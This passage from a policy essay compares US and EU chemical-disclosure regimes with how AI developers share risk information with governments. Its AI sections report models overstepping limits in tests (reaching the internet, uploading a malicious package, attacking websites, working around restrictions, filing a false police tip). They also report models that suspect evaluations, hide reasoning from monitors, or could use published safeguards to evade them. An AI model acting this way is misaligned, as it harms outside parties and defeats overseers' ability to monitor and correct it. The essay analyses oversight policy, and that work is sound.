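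The duty to report does not require anyone to look for danger, however. It covers information a company already possesses or knows, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, an estimate of the paperwork involved. In 2022–2024 the agency received an average of 552 notices a year from about 35 companies. Nearly all came from large and medium-sized firms, mainly because they can afford the toxicity tests that produce most of the notices. A small firm that never tests its chemicals has almost nothing to report, which fits Wagner's account of why companies benefit from ignorance.

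For companies that have something to report, the paperwork is cheap. The EPA estimates that each notice takes about 50 hours and costs about $5,000, for a total of $2.8 million a year across all notices. This excludes what a company loses when bad news reaches its customers or their lawyers, which may be far more. But the estimate suggests that developers could not easily refuse a similar duty by saying it would take too much staff time.

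### The catch in section 4

To make companies test a chemical that nobody had studied, the EPA had to use section 4. According to GAO (2005), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, the EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment were, or might be, substantially exposed to it.

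So the EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could demand more. Using quantity and exposure instead was less circular, but the EPA also had limited information about how people came into contact with chemicals, and companies held much of that information too.

Four years after the Toxic Substances Control Act passed, GAO (1980) found that no chemicals had been tested under it. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) reported that the EPA had received test results for 22 chemicals. By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

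Many of those chemicals probably didn't need new tests, and Greenwood's objection that such lists overstate what companies make applies here too. But the gap was also large among chemicals that companies certainly did make. In 1998 the EPA looked for six basic kinds of safety data on 2,863 chemicals with an annual volume above a million pounds. It found all six for about 7% of them and none for 43%.

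The EPA tried to avoid slow rulemaking by negotiating voluntary test agreements with companies. In 1984 a federal court held that these couldn't replace the rules the Act called for. The EPA then switched to consent agreements, which it regards as binding on the companies that sign them. Testing under these agreements usually begins within a year, but they work only if companies are willing to negotiate. By 2005 they covered about 60 chemicals.

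The EPA had more leverage over new chemicals, because companies had to notify it at least 90 days before starting production. Only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data, so the agency mostly estimated a chemical's danger by comparing it with similar ones. When it lacked the information to judge a chemical that might be dangerous, it could issue an order restricting production until it received that information. By 2005 it had issued such orders for more than 1,200 of 32,000 new chemicals. Companies had withdrawn their notices for another 1,600, sometimes after learning that the agency planned to impose controls.

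Some of those withdrawals may have kept useful products off the market. An EPA official told GAO that companies sometimes dropped a chemical because they doubted its sales would cover the cost of the tests. Requiring evidence can therefore work like a ban on products with small markets. This would matter less for a leading AI model, which is already very expensive to train.

In 2016, four decades after passing the Act, Congress revised it to give the EPA the simpler option of requiring tests by order instead of by rule. The EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*, last updated in April 2026, lists test orders for nine of the next 20 chemicals undergoing risk evaluation.

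### The Compliance Audit Program

Section 8(e) had no such catch, so companies should have been sending in their alarming studies since 1977. Several enforcement cases suggested that some were not. The EPA found that companies were weighing a worrying result against other evidence, deciding it mattered little, and leaving it in their files. Some companies replied that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its high fines discouraged anyone from going through old studies. The EPA denied changing its interpretation but responded to the complaint about fines.

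In February 1991 the EPA offered to settle all civil claims over the late reporting of studies that companies found by searching their files and then submitted. A company would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. It also had to accept that each study it submitted was a violation, give up its right to a hearing, and let the violations count against it if it broke the same rule again. The agency announced that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

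The original plan gave companies about six months to finish. EPA (1991) later allowed extensions for those with large volumes of records, but it looked unfavourably on requests from companies that had sent nothing so far. The programme finally ended in May 1996, and in October the agency announced settlements with the 123 companies that had joined. An earlier edition of the paperwork estimate, prepared by the EPA in about 2009, attributes roughly 10,500 notices to the programme. Combining the two editions gives the following record:

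| Source of the notices | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reporting, January 1977 to June 2005 | About 5,560 | About 195 |
| Compliance Audit Program | About 10,500 | One-off |
| Ordinary reporting, July 2005 to mid-December 2025 | About 9,160 | About 450 |

The programme produced as many notices as the EPA would have received in 54 years at the ordinary rate before 2005. The law had required immediate reporting for 14 years when the programme began, so the number of notices is strong evidence that many companies had not been complying.

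The companies had not necessarily hidden 10,500 dangers. The EPA's first check of a notice is not a risk assessment, and some of the studies may have turned out to matter little. The deal also gave companies a reason to send in doubtful cases. A company with only animal studies reached the $1 million cap at its 167th, after which each additional study cost nothing and brought protection from prosecution over it. Companies averaged about 85 notices, well below that point, but a few very large firms may have sent in most of them. Some companies may also have sincerely misread the law, which would make them less blameworthy, but the EPA would still have lacked the studies.

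Ordinary reporting more than doubled after 2005. The programme may have contributed by teaching companies what the agency expected, but companies may also have tested more, partly because of new European rules.

Some notices had large effects. Auer and colleagues recount that in the late 1990s companies' notices alerted the EPA to PFOS, a chemical used in stain repellents. Studies showed that it had serious effects on animals, hardly broke down in the environment and was present in people around the world. After talks with the agency, the American manufacturer voluntarily stopped making it, and the EPA then strictly limited the use of about 270 related chemicals. Officials needed the studies to start this process, though they did not have to impose a ban first.

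In the programme, leniency worked as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts, on companies that already had something to confess, but no company had to run a new test. Section 8(e) also generally excludes favourable results. GAO found that companies had no standing duty to submit results showing that an existing chemical was not toxic, although EPA officials said such results would improve their methods for predicting toxicity.

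### A voluntary programme with a list

In 1998 the EPA, an environmental group and two trade associations challenged companies to supply basic safety data on high-volume chemicals. By June 2007 companies had sponsored more than 2,200 of them, about 1,400 directly and the rest through international efforts. GAO (2006) noted that the industry had not agreed to supply data for over 200 other high-volume chemicals.

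This is a good result for a voluntary programme, and it suggests that companies will sometimes produce safety data without being legally required to. But the EPA had unusual advantages. It knew which chemicals it was asking about, so anyone could see which ones had no sponsor. It also asked for a standard set of data and could threaten the holdouts with a rule. Its position was much weaker when it tried a voluntary programme for nanomaterials ten years later.

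### The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program

Nanoscale materials have structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size a familiar substance can behave differently and may be toxic in different ways. But the Act distinguishes chemicals by their molecular identity, so if titanium dioxide was already on the EPA's list, a company could start making it as 10-nanometre particles without giving the 90 days' notice that a new chemical requires. The EPA therefore had no routine way of learning about many of these materials.

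The EPA launched the programme in January 2008, after three years of meetings and drafts. Its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes two parts. In the Basic Program, companies reported what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards, uses and exposure, and how they managed its risks. In the In-Depth Program, they would work with the agency on a plan for new tests and pay for some of them. In this report's terms, the EPA asked for level 2 cooperation in the Basic Program and level 4 in the In-Depth Program. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

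By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had submitted information on 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to. Most submissions described the material and its uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Only four companies joined the In-Depth Program, entering carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle.

To find out what was missing, the EPA compared the submissions it had received by September with two public databases, one of nanomaterials for sale and one of consumer products that seemed to contain them. From all three sources it identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably producing commercially at the nanoscale. Only 28 of these appeared in the submissions, and for 13 of those, companies had reported only research materials. Companies had therefore reported commercial production to the programme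 for only 15 of the 91 chemicals, about one in six.

The comparison is rough. Neither database checked companies' claims, and both included products that the Act doesn't cover, such as cosmetics. The total also depended on the EPA's decision to count a chemical in the first database as commercial if it appeared there in at least five forms. The databases left out products whose makers didn't advertise their nanoscale ingredients, so the true gap could have been larger or smaller.

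The EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful". It had obtained useful data in less than a year, including on how companies protected their workers, and discovered several firms that needed to file legal notices for their nanotubes and similar materials. But the agency conceded that companies had not reported about 90% of the different nanomaterials probably on the market. That share is higher than the share for chemicals because a single chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. The agency inferred from the response to the In-Depth Program that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

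In the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the scientist Richard Denison accused the EPA of having "squandered precious time". Denison had served on the committee that advised the EPA on its approach, and the group says the committee had urged the agency three years earlier to start developing compulsory measures alongside the voluntary programme. The group also complained that companies had kept much of the information from the public by claiming confidentiality. The EPA couldn't tell whether a participant had reported all of its materials or only a favourable selection.

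The EPA and its critics mostly agreed on the figures, but the EPA compared the programme with having no programme, while its critics compared it with what a risk assessment requires. The critics' standard seems right, because the agency set up the programme to provide a firmer scientific basis for regulation, and it can't estimate a material's danger from a description of its uses. Still, the submissions were worth having, and the voluntary programme would have been easier to defend if the agency had prepared a compulsory rule at the same time.

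Britain did no better with a similar voluntary scheme, which its environment department opened in September 2006. By December 2008 the scheme had received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from universities. The EPA concluded from such foreign schemes that voluntary reporting needs confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. Its own programme had all three and attracted more participants, but it still missed most of the market.

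The EPA issued a compulsory reporting rule in January 2017, and it took effect that August, more than nine years after the voluntary programme began. Companies that had recently made or processed nanoscale forms of existing chemicals had to report once on their production, uses and exposure, along with any health data they had or could reasonably obtain. Some small companies were exempt. The rule closed part of the gap at level 2 but did not require new tests.

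### No data, no market

The European Union took a different approach with its chemicals regulation, REACH, which came into force in June 2007 and follows the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must generally register it with safety information before selling it, and the requirements grow with the volume. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) explains that regulators can demand further tests when they need them. For chemicals of very high concern, a company must obtain authorisation, generally by showing that it can control the risks.

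This removes the option of selling an untested product, which was the profitable choice in the earlier worked example. It also solves the problem in section 4, since officials don't have to show that a chemical may be dangerous before they can ask about it.

But the list of required data can have gaps, like the American rules for bicycle brakes, and a company can satisfy it with poor studies unless officials check them. GAO compared the two laws while the new European Chemicals Agency was still hiring staff, so its comparison covers their design and doesn't measure how much better the European data turned out to be. The European principle also costs more than the American one, because companies have to pay to test many harmless chemicals that nobody can identify as harmless in advance.

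### Applying the records to AI

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with seven industries that regulators treat as safety-critical. It identifies new chemicals, pesticides and biological agents as the three most similar to AI, because all of them can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. The comparison is partly helpful and partly misleading for the narrower question of what companies tell governments.

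Far fewer companies develop frontier AI than sell nanomaterials. The EPA had to use two imperfect databases to work out who was selling nanomaterials, whereas anyone who follows the news can name the leading AI developers. If one of them refused to take part in a voluntary programme, officials would notice at once. In this respect, AI seems more like the high-volume chemicals, for which voluntary reporting worked fairly well. But officials can't list the models that developers use only in-house, just as the EPA couldn't list nanoscale versions of old chemicals. A government that wanted voluntary reporting to work would benefit from asking developers for that list first.

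A high participation rate is also less reassuring when there are few developers. A regulator that receives data on nine chemicals out of ten has learned a good deal about the chemical industry, but if four out of five AI developers cooperate, the fifth may be the one with the dangerous model.

A bigger difference is that AI has no agreed test equivalent to the standard animal study. Toxicologists can recognise a tumour in a rat, and the six kinds of basic data were agreed internationally. Even so, companies and the EPA were still arguing about what counted as a substantial risk 14 years after the duty began. An AI developer told to report "serious dangers" would have even more room to explain away a bad result. Publishing examples of reportable results from the start, such as a model that gets past its developer's access controls, would help. The EPA published its guide with examples in June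 1991, several months after offering companies the deal on late reports.

For the same reason, nobody could simply copy REACH. A regulator can't make sales conditional on data until it can specify which data to require. Production volume would also be a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. A chemical made in larger amounts usually reaches more people, but a model used by only a few hundred engineers could be more dangerous than one with millions of customers.

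Delay also matters more for AI than for chemicals. A study of a solvent is still useful if it reaches the EPA ten years late, because the solvent hasn't changed. AI developers replace their models within months, so an amnesty that took five years to complete, as the EPA's did, would produce reports on models that nobody used any more. The duty to report within 30 days is a better precedent, including its application to chemicals still in development, which are the nearest equivalent to models in internal deployment.

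The programmes differed in the chemicals they covered, what companies were asked to provide and the decade in which they ran, so the counts can't show how much of the difference came from compulsion. They also measure how much information was submitted, not how many people it protected. But within a single EPA programme, 29 companies and associations submitted existing information about their nanomaterials, while four companies agreed to help produce new test data. The agency, industry and year were the same, so they can't explain that gap. This is a reason not to assume that AI developers who readily answer questions will also pay for new evidence.

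Even after a company reports on a chemical, confidentiality claims can keep the information from other governments. In 2005, companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of notices for new chemicals. The EPA lacked the staff to challenge many of these claims, and it generally couldn't share the confidential information with state regulators or foreign governments. State officials told GAO they wanted toxicity data for their emergency plans. Canadian law already allowed the environment minister to share such information with governments that agreed to protect it, and industry representatives said they would accept a similar arrangement in the United States if it came with strict safeguards. An AI agency could agree with developers on terms for sharing confidential information before the first report arrives, so that it can pass a warning about a water supply to the people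 who run it.

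## What AI developers know that governments do not, and the reverse

The knowledge needed to assess AI risk is more scattered than the moral argument from superior knowledge implies. That argument rests on the premise that AI developers know something definite that officials don't, as a chemical company did when it had an alarming rat study in its files. Often they do. But several times in 2026, Anthropic discovered months late that its models or safeguards had gone wrong, and outside researchers who studied its internal data reached a bolder conclusion than the company had published.

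| Who knows | What they know | How others could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Training data and computing power, unreleased models, uses inside the company, logs of incidents | Questions, reports and inspection |
| Only governments | Classified information about weapons and attackers, some comparisons between companies | Briefings, or summaries without the secret parts |
| Either side, by testing | Whether someone can get past a safeguard, how well a model finds software flaws | Access to the model |
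| Nobody yet | How a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, how far AI will speed up AI research | New research |

Some items move from one row to another. Only the developer knows how well a model finds software flaws until the company releases it, and then any customer can measure this. A developer may also have an incident log but not know what it contains because no one has read it.

### Models that never leave the company

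Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers publish tests of it, and journalists and competitors look for its faults. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only inside a company produces no such signals. It may also be more dangerous than the version on sale. Companies often make in-house use of "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they may let a model change code, start training runs or give work to other AI systems.

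The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A regulator who received quarterly summaries might read about a model that the staff had already replaced. Kwon and Casper criticise current rules for this reason. Legislators wrote the rules for products with release dates, but a company can retrain an internal system continuously. Under the European rules, the developer decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

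Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem, in which overseeing internal models takes information that only an overseer could compel. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It would let officials request a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). But officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and they have no reason to start if the system stays inside the company. The EPA had much the same trouble ordering tests under section 4.

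The circle is easier to break for AI than it was for chemicals, because there are so few frontier developers that a government can question all of them without evidence that anything is wrong. Charnock and colleagues have drafted suitable questions about what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. For example, they ask whether the models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also ask whether the company has tried to find out if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. A developer that runs its models responsibly should already have most of the answers.

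Some of the answers are sensitive, partly because of a risk the chemical industry doesn't face. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could use a published description of the safeguards to evade them. They would publish summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels.

Two proposals from 2024 were meant to get such information shared before any law required it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argued that developers should report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and independent experts. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed a clearing house. Anyone who found a dangerous ability in a model would tell a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies able to prepare a defence.

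Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since adopted parts of the reporting idea, and their rules cover some internal use. But Charnock and colleagues note that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about that use. There has been less progress on the clearing house. In the United States, the testing centre's voluntary agreements at least give developers an office to contact. In Britain, witnesses told MPs that reporting arrangements remain fragmented, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

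Even with a good questionnaire, the company writes the answers. To find out how much that matters, someone has to compare what the company publishes with its records, which METR had a chance to do in 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for risk because faster research leaves everyone else less time to prepare for what the next model can do. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's conclusions, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, were that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR, and that AI caused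 most of the acceleration. METR was also quite uncertain about AI's share.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's released models fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump, when the Mythos model appeared. The scores of the unreleased models rule out that pattern. Even METR's staff, who had evaluated AI models for years, had not expected a substantial speed-up, he writes. A government could have bought and tested every Anthropic product on the market and still missed the acceleration, which is strong evidence that governments need developers' cooperation to assess risk.

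Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. METR was therefore partly confirming what the company had already half disclosed. That confirmation was still useful because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and an investor or an official might well have taken a claim of rapid progress for advertising.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, covered by Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its main systems and that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a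 central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

A reader told that a number is "not yet 2" could imagine 1.3. Grossman's suspicious buyer would have correctly assumed a figure just under 2, but few people read corporate reports that way. METR concluded that the public report had understated the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated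 progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

In May, METR had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

METR's findings warrant caution, partly because they concern a single company, which volunteered. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. METR's view of what might slow the research down also changed several times as more detailed data arrived. An inspector who saw only the first batch of files would have reached a different conclusion, which suggests that a government needs continuing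 access more than it needs one large delivery of documents.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

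Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is stronger than most arguments for secrecy, because the evidence that accelerating research is dangerous partly consists of the methods that accelerate it. By contrast, a developer can report that its model attacks water systems without explaining how it trained the model.

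Commercial sensitivity is an argument against publication. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not prevent a company from sharing material in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

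Byrne seems to have the better argument about the reason White gave. A confidential copy helps competitors only if somebody leaks it. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians can guard trade secrets, but then it could offer the evidence to the AI Security Institute, which already handles unreleased models. White wrote appreciatively of the company's work with the institute but didn't make that offer. So in early December METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had seen evidence about a serious risk, and Anthropic would not show that evidence to an elected committee. A developer may have good reasons to prefer one outsider to another, but showing evidence to METR doesn't inform any government.

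### What governments know

A company may be unable to look up the correct answer to a question about nuclear weapons because that answer is secret. To check its model's answer, it has to ask someone with a security clearance or guess. Governments may also know more about attackers. A developer can measure how often its model breaks into a test network, but intelligence agencies may be the only people who know that a hostile group has been studying the real network. Without that information, the developer can estimate what its model can do, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

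Governments can also compare companies. If their testers have examined confidential models from four developers, they can tell whether a worrying result is limited to one of them. METR's study shows why this is useful. A doubling at Anthropic might mean that the whole industry has accelerated or that Anthropic alone has pulled ahead, which would call for different responses. Anthropic's own records can't show which has happened, even if it shares them all.

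Governments have less exclusive access to this kind of knowledge than to classified intelligence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. But all of these comparisons required the companies' consent. A developer worried about how it would look beside its competitors could decline, and a private evaluator could not make it take part.

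A one-way duty to report would often produce a poor estimate of risk, because developers and governments each have only part of the information needed. Suppose a developer tells an agency that its model can reproduce a certain laboratory technique. The finding is urgent if officials know of a group that lacks only that technique, but it hardly matters if they know that every relevant group mastered it long ago. The developer can't choose sensible safeguards unless officials at least hint at which is true.

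### What testing adds

Neither side needs the other's files to learn whether a safeguard works. The US testing centre and the British institute have both found weaknesses that developers had missed, which the developers then fixed. Outsiders without secret intelligence can find such weaknesses too. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

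Three weeks is a short time to find faults that the systems' developers had overlooked. The developers knew far more about the design, but someone who builds a filter is likely to test it against the attacks he had in mind while building it. Knowing a system better therefore doesn't imply knowing its faults better. In these cases the developers could not have reported the weaknesses, since they didn't know of them, but they could let others look for them.

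### Records that nobody had read

Developers can also be unaware of events that their own computers have recorded. In July 2026 Anthropic revealed that three of its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

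The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By then the evidence had been in its own records for about three months. If an official had asked in June whether any model had attacked an outside company, an honest employee would have said no.

On 9 October Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

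Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". They had received the tip, which ended up marked as spam. But a false tip from a machine looks much like one from a person, and only Anthropic had the records needed to tell them apart.

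Safeguards can also fail without the developer noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, highlights a disclosure that one of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. A duty to report known problems would not have alerted governments to the gap during those months, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

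These episodes reflect badly on Anthropic's monitoring, though less badly on its candour, since it published them. Other developers have not necessarily had fewer. They may have looked less hard or disclosed less, and an outsider trying to tell either from a clean record faces Dye's problem. Anthropic has become quicker to notice such episodes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects in real time when a model probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

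So a developer's advantage is often that it has the records, which doesn't mean it understands them. This strengthens the case for a duty to search one's own logs, a form of producing new evidence, because hardly anyone else can do it. The developer has both the transcripts and the models to read them with, whereas no regulator could have read hundreds of millions of transcripts until recently, and few could afford to now.

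### Questions that neither side can answer

Some records remain ambiguous even after careful study. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Yet METR estimated that the company's progress was only about twice as fast. The staff may have overestimated, or they may have finished their own tasks faster and then waited for experiments to run. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

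The British government is no more certain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, citing a letter from the AI Security Institute, told a parliamentary committee that there was clear evidence that companies increasingly use their current models to build the next ones. But he called it highly uncertain whether AI systems would soon build more powerful successors without human help. The Bulgarian news site Taralezh relayed his remarks from Reuters.

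Testers also can't rule out that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, as a person might during an inspection. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that when it examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

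Suppose testers run 100 cases and see no misbehaviour, but the model voices suspicion that it is being tested in 96 of them. If its suspicions don't affect its behaviour, the testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 3% of the time. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, however, only the other four cases are informative, and at the same confidence level it could still misbehave up to 53% of the time when it doesn't suspect one. Even this assumes that the model had no suspicions in those four cases, when it may have had some and not voiced them.

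Anthropic has the same difficulty. According to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security, the company acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Pre-release access to the model does not solve this problem for government testers. Logs of ordinary work inside the company might help, because a model has less reason to suspect a test there, which is another reason to treat records of internal use as the most valuable thing that only developers hold.

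### Employees as a source

A government can ask only about what it suspects, and a company's official answers contain only what its managers know and choose to pass on. An engineer who has watched a model misbehave can report what the government didn't think to ask about and what managers didn't know or left out. In late November 2026, Axios published warnings from more than two dozen sources about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the warnings, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

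Anonymous accounts of this kind are mainly useful as a reason to investigate. A reader can't tell how often the behaviour occurred or whether the sources saw it themselves. A government office that received the same warning in confidence could ask for the transcripts.

Former employees of AI companies told the House of Commons committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives to speaking up, the Society for Computers & Law reports. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about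 safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. As Korbak understood it, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

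An outsider who hasn't seen what the researchers shared can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator may still pass on more than the rules allow. A company also has good reason to control details that would help competitors or thieves. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on which account is right. Saying nothing is now the safest course for an OpenAI engineer with a worrying result, who has to wonder whether talking to an evaluator will count as work or as a breach of trust.

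Clear permission in advance would remove some of this doubt. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An Anthropic engineer who tells METR about a bad result is therefore following company policy. A government could ask developers to extend the same permission to its own testers. But an employer can withdraw its permission, so an engineer with a complaint about the employer would still need legal protection.

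## What the law requires of AI developers and what limits it

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who work on the gravest risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager with power to investigate. The rule doesn't protect reports to private evaluators such as METR. In Europe, workers can report suspected violations of the EU's AI Act through a confidential online tool, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

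Both laws also require the companies themselves to give officials certain information. The European law requires far more, and it is the only one in force that covers most of the five levels of cooperation.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies place on the European market, wherever they built them. It imposes its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and all the leading American developers have trained models above that threshold.

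Under Article 53, a provider (roughly, the company that puts a model on the market) must write technical documentation, keep it current and supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. This is mostly level 2 cooperation.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty to evaluate is level 4 cooperation, and it removes the advantage that American chemical law gave to companies with no studies on file.

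Article 91 lets the Commission ask questions, which is level 1. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission doesn't need evidence of danger before it asks, so it avoids the problem the EPA had under section 4.

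If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) says that officials may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can demand the kind of access that Anthropic voluntarily gave six METR employees. It can also make a provider switch off any logs that would reveal what the testers tried, which makes it harder for the company to prepare its next model for the same test.

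The Act has no general waiting period before release, so it rarely reaches level 5. In an emergency, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Article 93 also lets the Commission require new safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this takes longer.

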